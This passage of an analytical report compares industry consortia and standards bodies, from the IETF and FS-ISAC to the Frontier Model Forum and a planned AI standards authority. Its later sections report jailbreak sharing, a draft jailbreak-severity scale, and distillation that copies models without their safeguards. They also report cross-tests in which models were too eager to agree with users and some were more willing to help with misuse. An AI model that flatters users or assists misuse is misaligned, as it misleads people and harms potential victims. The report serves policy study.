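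As with INPO, compulsory membership leaves almost no similar firms outside to compare with members. Firms and people can still change their line of business, however. Someone whom FINRA bars from brokerage may be able to sell insurance instead, so a fall in misconduct among brokers could partly reflect misconduct moving to other industries. A law that made membership compulsory only for companies that sell frontier models might likewise lead a developer to give its model away.

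SAFA's planners modeled it on FINRA, but their current plan has no government oversight, as Stan reported, and they haven't set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Unless a law requires developers to join, a developer that dislikes SAFA's rules could leave and keep selling its models. Expulsion would then hurt a developer only as much as its customers, insurers or business partners cared about membership, so SAFA's position would be closer to the chemical association's than to FINRA's.

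## Speed, participation and leaks in standards committees and threat-sharing groups

AI consortia mostly work to agree on methods and share warnings, and computer security firms have done both for decades. Their record gives some idea of how long rivals take to agree, how many members of a sharing group contribute, and what happens when a member leaks.

### How long it takes to agree on an internet standard

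The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no entry criteria, so anyone can join a working group's email list or submit a draft. Twenty-one people came to its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe's *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006).

A working group approves a draft by "rough consensus", which means well over half of the active participants support it. The chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus, and a senior board then reviews the draft.

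In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) examined whether commercial interests slowed standard setting. He followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, and measured delay as the number of days from a draft's first version to its last. Standards took 774 days on average, or just over two years.

Over roughly the same period, the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% to more than 80%. Simcoe calculated a similar share for each working group from the email addresses on its list and called it the "suit-to-beard ratio".

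A group with a larger share of companies might also be working on harder technology, which would take longer even without disagreement. Simcoe accounted for this by comparing standards with the guidance and experimental ideas that working groups also publish but the IETF doesn't endorse as standards. These documents go through the same review, but nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If a larger share of companies delays standards but not these other documents, the likely cause is conflict over the standards.

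Simcoe found that each percentage-point increase in the share of companies added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to documents that were not standards.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Similar documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
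| All documents, allowing for drafts that switched type during review | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 |

The delay from 30 extra points could therefore be between four months and a year, but all five estimates are statistically significant and have the same sign.

Companies had a lot to fight over, because a company whose technology becomes the standard may earn licence fees and avoid redesigning its products. Microsoft and AOL, for example, both submitted proposals to a group working on instant messaging while they were competing for that market. An AI developer might likewise fight over a safety test that its model fails, but would have less reason to fight over a note on how to run the test. A consortium could publish a new test as experimental first and debate later whether members must use it.

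In Simcoe's comparison, standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than otherwise similar standards. He suggested that these authors have little to trade with large companies because they work on only one or two standards. The evidence for this delay is weaker, because the difference fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents from the same working group.

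### Was it the number of people?

These findings are about group composition. Simcoe didn't estimate how much one more participant slows a group down, and the IETF became more commercial as it grew.

His comparison does give a clue, though, because a group slowed by crowding should be slow with both types of document. The time needed for standards grew by 49 days a year, and the time needed for the other documents grew by 31. So nearly two-thirds of the slowdown also affected documents that companies had little reason to fight over. The number of people could explain some of that, but so could more complicated technology or a longer queue for review.

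In Simcoe's theoretical model, adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay in reaching agreement. Each member has its own technology and holds out in the hope that the group will choose it. With four equally good technologies, a member has a 25% chance of winning, but with 20 it has only a 5% chance and so less reason to hold out. This conflicts with the simple calculation that every extra vote makes unanimity less likely. That calculation treats votes as chance events, while Simcoe's members weigh what they might gain against what they would lose by waiting. The model fits a group choosing between rival methods, but it fits less well if members object for reasons unrelated to winning, such as a legal duty.

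Some of the delay may have been useful, since other standards documents later cited the slower standards more often. But important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

More recent evidence from the IETF also suggests that group size isn't the main problem. Castro (2022), in *Quo vadis IETF*, reported that the time to publish a document had tripled while the number of people taking part by email had fallen. *Speed of the standards process*, a post on an IETF mailing list, blamed complexity. New documents refer to more of the older ones, and more than 30% of those published in 2020 updated or replaced an earlier document. Work on an AI consortium's test methods could slow down in the same way, even if nobody new joined, because each change might make earlier results harder to compare.

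The most direct later evidence on size is a master's thesis, *Success in ICT Standards Development* (Basile, 2025), which compared 92 consortia in information and communications technology, counting only members with a say in decisions. Larger consortia produced fewer technical documents, as did those whose members came from a wider range of industries, and consortia that were both large and diverse did especially badly. Basile had expected output to rise with size up to a point and then fall. Neither size nor diversity was related to how long a consortium lasted.

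Basile's result supports small decision-making groups only weakly, because large consortia may take on harder problems and counting documents doesn't measure their quality. The result also doesn't apply to members that can comment but not vote, so it isn't evidence against a consortium with a small voting committee and hundreds of other participants.

Which firms are in the group may matter more than how many there are. *Do ties really bind* (2014) found that the firms most likely to delay a standard were central in the network of commercial relationships but on the edge of the knowledge-sharing network. They probably had the most to lose from a change to the current technology. In an AI consortium, such a firm might be a developer with many business customers and few research partners. Admitting one could slow the group more than admitting ten university laboratories.

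### Why rivals hold back warnings

Members of a standards committee can see when someone is blocking a proposal, but it is much harder to notice when a firm keeps a warning to itself. Economists have modelled why a firm might do this.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn considered firms that can learn from each other's security work. In an invented example, two firms each need 90 units of security work to be safe, and each can use half of the work the other shares.

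| | Firm A's spending | Firm B's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 90 | 90 |
| Both share | 60 | 60 |
| Only B shares | 45 | 90 |

If A and B both share their information, each does 60 units of work and gets the other 30 from its partner. But A does better by withholding its information while B shares. B then has to do all 90 units itself, which gives it more to share, so A needs to do only 45. B can reason the same way, and then neither shares and both are back to doing 90 units.

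Gordon and his co-authors found that sharing information lowers each firm's spending but can still improve security. They concluded that without an incentive to share, firms would try to free ride and the benefit would be lost. A consortium could, for instance, refund part of the membership fee to firms that contribute, though it would have to avoid paying for worthless reports.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modelled two firms that sell competing products to customers who care about security. In this model, sharing information and spending on security each give a firm more reason to do the other. Sharing is worth more when the products are close substitutes, because better security makes both products more attractive, which eases the pressure to cut prices. Larger firms also benefit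 more from sharing.

These firms still have reasons to share too little. Reporting a breach can damage a firm's reputation if the news gets out, and a firm deciding alone has no reason to consider the benefit to its rival.

Gal-Or and Ghose's model is encouraging for a group like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large and compete closely. But its result depends on customers rewarding security. If customers choose an AI model mainly for its coding ability, sharing a jailbreak will do little for the firm that found it. Both models concern group composition and incentives, but neither predicts how sharing changes as a group grows from six members to 60.

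### A free programme with few contributors

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Participants' computers exchange technical signs of an attack, called indicators, along with ways of blocking it. Companies, federal agencies, local governments and foreign partners can join for free. A company has to sign terms of use but doesn't have to contribute anything.

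These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), which reviews the programme every two years.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
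| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The number of participants explains little of the change in the number of indicators shared. In 2021 participation fell by half, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. The next year participation fell by 10% and the number of indicators fell by 92%, mainly because one federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It reportedly had security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

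The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the year's total would have been less than 2 million. This is an extreme case of Olson's point that large members do most of the work.

The platform passes on data from its own customers, so its single membership may represent many organisations. A consortium that wants information from hundreds of companies might do better to recruit a few firms that already serve them, such as cloud providers, than to admit every company. It would then depend heavily on those few firms.

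Very few AIS participants both sent and received indicators. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government, about 3% of those taking part, were sending them. DHS OIG concluded in 2020 that CISA had made little progress on the quality of its information, partly because of the small number of contributors, late technical standards and a shortage of staff.

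The total for 2024 probably counts many items twice, because the cybersecurity platform added more than 4 million items to each of the two collections. The total also doesn't measure quality, and one early warning of a new attack is worth more than a million indicators of attacks that everyone already blocks.

How bad the 3% figure is depends on what AIS is for. If it is mainly a way for the government to broadcast warnings, including a small company that only listens costs almost nothing extra and makes that company safer. If it is meant to be an exchange, it has failed with most of its members. An AI consortium could also let some members only receive warnings, as long as it doesn't count them when it judges how much sharing goes on.

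DHS OIG blamed the fall in participation on CISA's poor efforts to recruit and keep members. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that an earlier fall drew the same criticism. Poor outreach may explain why few organisations joined, but it explains less convincingly why half of them left in a single year.

Participants' feedback on AIS is inconclusive. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed said AIS was useful, but satisfied users were probably more likely to reply. CISA put the average running cost at $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

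AIS offered free entry and did not require participants to contribute, and few did, as the theory of free riding predicts. But nobody ran a version of AIS with stricter rules, so it is impossible to say how much AIS's own rules mattered. A duty to contribute might have driven most participants away.

### A paid centre and its labels

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit that financial firms set up in 1999. It serves a single industry and mainly admits financial institutions such as banks, insurers and investment firms, which pay fees based on their size. It has several thousand members, many more than AIS had at its peak.

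FS-ISAC has also offered membership in tiers based only on what members paid. At one time, firms in the free tier received only the most urgent alerts, while firms in the higher tiers paid for more user accounts and services.

Secrecy depends more on a separate system, the Traffic Light Protocol. Whoever shares an item labels it to show how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022.

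| Label | Who may see the item |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A bank might put a red label on the name of an employee suspected of helping thieves, and a green label on the address of a fake website so that other banks can block it.

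The labels let a large group keep some of the secrecy of a small one, because only those who receive an item can leak it. An AI consortium could label a new jailbreak the same way, restricting the working prompt to a few engineers while telling every member which safeguard it defeats.

A label can't stop someone from forwarding an email, though. It works if recipients follow it out of habit or because they don't want to lose access. FS-ISAC also lets members submit reports anonymously, which reduces the reputational risk of admitting a breach. However, anonymity makes contributions harder to credit unless the centre's staff know who sent them.

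FS-ISAC charges for entry and still has thousands of members, but this isn't evidence that fees make firms share. FS-ISAC also differs from AIS in who runs it, who can join, and how much control members have over their information, and any of these could matter more than the fee. The number of members also doesn't show how many contribute.

Sharing threat information may also be easier for banks than for AI developers. Banks compete over interest rates and service, and the same thieves often attack all of them with the same methods. A jailbreak may work on only one developer's model, and reporting it could reveal how that model's safeguards work.

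### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies technical details of flaws in Microsoft's software before Microsoft releases the fix to the public. This lets their antivirus and network products start blocking attacks right away. To join, a company must make products that protect Microsoft's customers, must not sell tools for attacking computers, and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Most members get 24 hours' notice, and a more closely vetted group gets several days.

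Information about a software flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders. Once Microsoft releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, but customers can install it. If the information leaks before the release, attackers can use it before any customer has the patch.

Two episodes in the programme's history are often told together, but the evidence for a leak is much stronger in the first.

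| | What is established | What remains suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Microsoft found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it | Whether anyone at the company meant to help attackers |
| 2025 | Attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft then restricted what some members receive | Whether the attackers learned of the flaws from a member |

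In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Within days, code to exploit it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his own report. The code also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number, which suggested that the code had probably come from material Microsoft had prepared for its partners. In May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled one of those partners.

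The evidence from 2025 is mostly about timing. Microsoft told members of its programme about the SharePoint flaws in late June and early July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a member that buys information about software flaws. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes. It blamed several groups of Chinese hackers, including two that it linked to the state.

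A leak would explain the timing, but the attackers could also have found the flaws on their own, and a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. Later attacks got around the first patches, and attackers could have learned how by studying those patches.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description instead, and only when Microsoft releases the patch. Microsoft made this change without naming any member as the source of a leak.

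Microsoft expelled DPTech for what it had done, but it restricted the other companies because of what the law might require them to do. Even an honest company could be restricted on those grounds, since a confidentiality agreement doesn't release a member from its own country's laws. An AI consortium should therefore ask all applicants, American and European as well as Chinese, which governments could make them hand over the information it shares with them.

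The restriction also puts the restricted companies' customers at risk, because they may get protection later than everyone else, when attackers are most active. Microsoft reduced that risk by giving these companies less information, and giving it later, instead of expelling them.

Neither episode is strong evidence about the effect of group size. The programme with dozens of companies had only one confirmed leak in 17 years, but leaks are hard to detect, and attackers who learn of a flaw in advance have good reason not to publish it. In 2012, by contrast, the code was posted online, where the man who had found the flaw could recognise his own work.

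## The small groups formed by frontier AI developers

The leading AI developers have formed several small groups with overlapping members. Six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), three of those six are planning a standards body, and two have tested each other's models. The groups that require more of their members tend to be smaller, though with so few groups this could be a coincidence.

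### From four members to six

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* page lists its announcements and papers up to the summer of 2026, and none of them announces another new member.

The two additions don't seem to have slowed the forum down. In the ten months before they joined, it published two issue briefs, one on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and one on measuring the computing power used in training. In the next 26 months it published 21 briefs and technical reports, about four times as many per month. But the forum had no executive director until October 2023, and new organisations usually publish little at first, so its output would probably have risen with four members too. The briefs are also easier to agree on than binding rules, because they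 only give advice.

In February 2024 the forum itself joined what is now the NIST AI Consortium, which has hundreds of members. The forum's six members can therefore keep confidential information among themselves and still contribute to the consortium's shared methods.

The safety record is the hardest of the forum's entry criteria to judge from outside. To meet it, a firm must, among other things, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks. All six members have done so, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These "frontier AI frameworks" set out which risks a company looks for, what level of capability triggers extra scrutiny, and what safeguards follow. All six treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

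This part of the criterion may not exclude many serious developers. The frameworks follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed at a government summit in Seoul in 2024. Cohere, Mistral and xAI signed them too, and none of the three belongs to the forum. Signing does not guarantee that a company will publish a framework, and a published framework can still be weak. Two companies could both have published guidelines even if one adds safeguards when a model gives a novice any useful help with a cyberattack and the other waits until the model can run the whole attack alone.

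The forum doesn't say who decides on applications, but since its members make up the board, an applicant probably needs the approval of its competitors.

### Who else could pass the capability test

The forum compares an applicant's model only with models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can be almost a year behind the leader and still pass.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models (those anyone can download and run) were about four months behind the best closed ones. An open model four months behind in October 2026 would be about as good as the leading model of June 2026. To pass, it would only have to beat the best model in wide deployment by October 2025, so it would have about eight months to spare.

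If capability were the only criterion, several developers outside the forum would qualify on Epoch's figures, probably including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Other companies would also have room to catch up, since any developer less than 12 months behind would qualify.

The estimate is for the best open models, so it doesn't apply to every company that releases an open model. A developer may be close to the leaders on coding and much further behind on other tasks. The forum's definition doesn't name any benchmarks, so the forum has some freedom in deciding close cases.

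The definition also becomes easier to meet if leading companies restrict their releases. Suppose the best model of October 2025 had gone to only 50 vetted customers. It arguably wouldn't have been widely deployed, so an applicant a year later would have to beat only the second-best model. The more companies hold back their strongest models for safety reasons, the further the forum's threshold could fall behind what the best models can do.

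The Frontier Model Forum also accepts the ability to deploy frontier models at scale as a qualification, so a company may not need to build a model to join. A cloud provider that sells access to other companies' models could meet that condition. Including cloud providers makes sense for information sharing, because a provider that hosts several developers' models may see an attack on one model before it spreads to the others.

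So the capability criterion doesn't explain why the forum has only six members. Other developers may have failed the safety criterion, or they may never have applied because they didn't want to pay for membership or work with their rivals. The forum hasn't announced any rejections, so outsiders can't tell which of these reasons apply.

### What the six companies share

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum asked it to set up information sharing when they launched it, but its members didn't sign an agreement until March 2025, 20 months later. The forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and how to protect the firms legally, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Simcoe found that internet standards took just over two years on average, in groups that anyone could join. The comparison is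 rough, because he started counting only when somebody submitted a draft, but it suggests that a small group of rivals can take a long time to agree when they have a lot to lose.

In the meantime, the forum started with less sensitive material. It briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped notify the relevant researchers at other firms. In Weber's experiment, groups built trust by starting with two players and adding more. The forum kept the same members and gradually had them share more sensitive material, which may work similarly.

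The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, most of them clearly defensive, such as preparing for an incident. Training is a harder case. A firm may use what it learns to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) and train its model to close a known safety gap. If Anthropic reports a jailbreak that makes models write malware, for example, OpenAI may train its own model to resist it, even though this also makes the model easier to sell to a bank. OpenAI may not use the same report to make its model better at ordinary programming.

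Rivals would struggle to detect that kind of misuse, since they can't see each other's training data. The forum has published the permitted uses but no penalty for other uses, so members may rely mainly on the threat that the others will stop sharing.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads. It said members had also produced datasets for testing how models respond. This is more specific than the forum's claim that sharing had led to improvements, but the forum hadn't released the guidance or the data for outsiders to check.

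The forum could give better evidence, without revealing any attacks, by publishing how many reports each unnamed member sent and how long the others took to fix the reported problems. Similar figures for the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme showed that one participant supplied most of the material. Sharing in the forum is also voluntary, so one of its six signatories could likewise supply most of the reports, and some may supply none.

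### A common scale for jailbreaks

The forum's most easily checked product so far may be a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it released for public comment in late 2026. Many companies already have their own scales, so one firm may rate a jailbreak "serious" while another rates it "moderate". A common scale would help a firm that receives several reports decide which jailbreak to fix first.

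Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools |
| Capability scope | How many kinds of attack it helps with |
| Ease of deployment | How easily an attacker can use it |
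| Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker can find it |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how high or low the final rating can be. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic would score zero for capability gain unless the model made the attack better than what attackers can already buy on the black market. A score of three means the jailbroken model is about as useful to an attacker as one with no safeguards.

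This means developers outside the forum can affect a member's ratings. If an open model with weak safeguards becomes able to carry out the same attack, a jailbreak of a member's model adds less to what attackers can do, so the jailbreak's score should fall. The members' safeguards would protect fewer people, even though they hadn't become weaker. This could happen quickly, since open models are only about four months behind. The forum therefore has a strong reason to care about safety at companies it hasn't admitted.

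Six companies sponsored the draft. Anyone could comment on it until 21 December, and the forum advised against relying on it before then. A small group can write a draft and ask a larger one for criticism without needing hundreds of organisations to agree on every line. But the members still decide which comments to accept, and they have an interest in a scale that doesn't make their own models look bad.

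### Letting non-members share

The Frontier Model Forum also plans to share information with companies that aren't members. In February it announced a voluntary pilot, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this expansion and was also exploring ways to share information with governments.

The pilot would separate access to information from membership. A developer might be able to exchange warnings without joining the board or committing to three years of fees. This would suit a small company with a good security team, and existing members could see how a newcomer behaved before giving it a say in the forum's decisions.

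Adding members could increase the risk of leaks only modestly if the forum chose them carefully. Suppose each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking a given secret. Adding two companies to the six would raise the chance of at least one leak from 11% to 15%. In return, the forum would learn about attacks on two more sets of models.

Payment could be a bigger problem. If outsiders get the same warnings without paying, members may see less reason to keep paying. The forum could ask non-members for a fee or for reports of their own, or it could give them only the warnings that affect their models. The forum hasn't published the conditions for the pilot. The experiments on growing groups also suggest admitting companies one at a time, because existing members cut their contributions when they learned that several newcomers would arrive together.

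### Warnings about copying

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information about rivals that try to copy their models. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing a Bloomberg report, says the three companies coordinate this work through the forum.

The copying method is called distillation. A company sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. This can produce a similar model at a much lower cost. AI companies also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

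OpenAI has told the US government that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract value from American models. The American companies have a clear commercial reason to stop this. They have spent enormous sums on their models and need customers to pay for access, while many Chinese models are cheaper to use.

Copying also raises a safety concern, because a copied model may acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If a company then releases the copy for anyone to download, the original developer can't monitor how people use it. The forum published a brief called *Adversarial Distillation* in February 2026, so it treats at least some copying as part of its safety and security work.

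Which motive matters more depends on what the copier collects and how the companies respond. Warning other developers about a network of fake accounts is useful for safety if the accounts ask thousands of questions about making pathogens, but it mostly protects revenue if they ask for marketing slogans. Blocking fake accounts is also easier to defend on safety grounds than jointly refusing to serve a named competitor. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, technical warnings are on firmer legal ground than coordination over capabilities or release dates.

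The 2025 agreement could cover some of these warnings. Its "threats" category includes attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, which fits someone copying a model through fake accounts better than a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. It is unclear whether the three companies share the warnings under this agreement. If they do, it allows them to use the warnings only for safety and security.

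AI companies have an unusually good reason to share information about attempts to copy their models. Someone whom OpenAI blocks may try Anthropic next, and a cheap copy takes customers from both. Reporting a copying attempt is also less embarrassing for a company than admitting that its safeguards failed. This sharing is therefore weak evidence that the companies would readily tell each other about their own mistakes.

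It also makes the forum harder to enlarge. A Chinese developer might pass the capability test, publish a framework and offer to pay the fees. But if the members suspected it of copying their models, admitting it could reveal how they detect copying. They could withhold warnings about copying and share only jailbreaks with the newcomer, but they might prefer to keep it out. The forum would then lose a chance to influence a developer whose models many people use.

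### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published the results in August. Each used its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. The companies turned off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model can answer them.

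| Tester | Models | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |

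Some of the results make it hard to call one model safer than another. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers. A doctor might prefer models that refuse more often, but someone looking for ideas might not. Anthropic also found that every model it studied except o3, including its own, was sometimes too eager to agree with the user.

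A company that tests only its own models may miss faults that its tests weren't designed to find. An outside team brings different tests, and a rival's team has the skill to run them well and little reason to overlook faults. But a rival might also choose tests that favor its own models. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each knew its own models much better than the other's.

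Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic let the other test an unreleased model, so the exercise couldn't delay a launch. Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August after the testing had finished. Testing a model before release would be more useful for safety, but it would also show a competitor what the developer was about to release.

As a group, the six members of the forum have published advice on evaluations and third-party assessments, but no exercise in which they tested one another. Part of the reason may be the amount of work. Two companies testing each other have to arrange two sets of tests, but six companies all testing one another have to arrange 30, and each has to relax its safeguards for five rivals instead of one.

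Two companies can also respond to each other directly. If OpenAI had published an unfair account of Claude, Anthropic could have answered with its own results or refused to take part again. In a group of six, a company that withdrew over one unfair report would also stop working with the four members that had done nothing wrong.

But group size may not explain why two companies did something that six haven't. The forum's members may not have wanted to test one another, or may have done so privately. Microsoft and Amazon also have large commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which could complicate published comparisons. A group of six could have each member test just one other, which would require six sets of tests instead of 30.

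An arrangement between two companies is also fragile. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If that access had ended too, no third company would have been there to continue the work.

### Three companies plan a standards authority

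In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before public release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

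The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. The discussions therefore weren't simply a response to that month's alarm about AI.

The planned body has the tentative name of Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and its planners hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 gives the fullest account of what it would do:

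- support tests of models by third parties before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- approve independent auditors

The planners hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. Testing would require money, computing power and access to unreleased models, while setting standards would take only a relatively small staff. A company therefore has more reason to care who controls a body that tests models than one that only sets standards.

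### The plan for government oversight

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan reported that the draft didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from two powerful companies would make an order harder to support.

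According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. This made it easier for them to start, because they no longer had to persuade the companies most opposed to the idea, but it also removed the most obvious way to make those companies take part.

Starting with three willing companies fits Downs and colleagues' argument for admitting the keenest members first. That approach depends on a decision rule that stops later members from weakening the tests, and SAFA's planners hadn't published one.

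### Who would write the rules and who would follow them

SAFA's membership rules were also undecided. 李 reported that the planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Assessment is separate from membership, so SAFA might assess a developer that had no vote on its standards, or admit a member with no model that needed assessment.

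This distinction is central to the complaint from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the leading companies deciding who writes them. According to 李, others in the industry also feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially those with open models.

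Much depends on how SAFA decides which models need assessment. The first two rules in the table are invented, and the third is the FMF's definition. The calculation assumes that an open model stays four months behind the leader.

| A model needs assessment if it matches | When the open model would reach that level |
|---|---|
| The best model on the day SAFA starts | After about four months |
| The best model at the time | Never |
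| The best model that has been in wide deployment for 12 months | It already has |

The second rule would exclude the open model for as long as it stayed behind. That might save its developer the cost of an assessment, but the developer could lose many customers if banks and governments started buying only from developers that SAFA had assessed.

The second rule is also bad for safety. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when a rival releases a better one four months later. An open model may even be more dangerous, because its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A fixed threshold based on dangerous capabilities would bring in any developer whose model reached it, regardless of how far ahead the leaders were.

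Choosing a chief executive from outside the three companies could ease the fear that rivals will judge each other. The planners have considered outsiders including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. A chief executive who could decide on applications and assessments without the founders' approval would have some independence. But the founders would still provide much of the money, and they could presumably choose a replacement.

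According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern. The FMF already does some of the work SAFA would do, including advising on third-party assessments. SAFA would add something if it could require members to do what the FMF only recommends.

### Why a company joins one group and not another

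The table shows which companies have taken part in each of these groups, according to published accounts. It also includes the Trump administration's AI accord, under which companies promise to monitor the safety of their own models.

| Company | FMF | Tests of each other's models | Sharing about copying | Planning SAFA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | | | | |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
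| Google | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | | | | |
| Nvidia | | | | | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | | | | | Yes |

Meta belongs to the forum and signed the accord but opposes a body like SAFA. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

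The accord fits that view. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each signer agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim to have a committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Meta can do all of this without letting Google or OpenAI judge its models. It can also choose which information to share in the forum. SAFA, by contrast, might hold Meta to standards that its competitors had written.

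Meta may have had other reasons, such as pleasing the White House or avoiding the cost of outside tests. But lower fees or an easier capability test wouldn't persuade it to join SAFA if it mainly objects to being judged by rivals. A vote on the standards or assessors who don't answer to the founders might.

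## Large AI consortia and the government testing network

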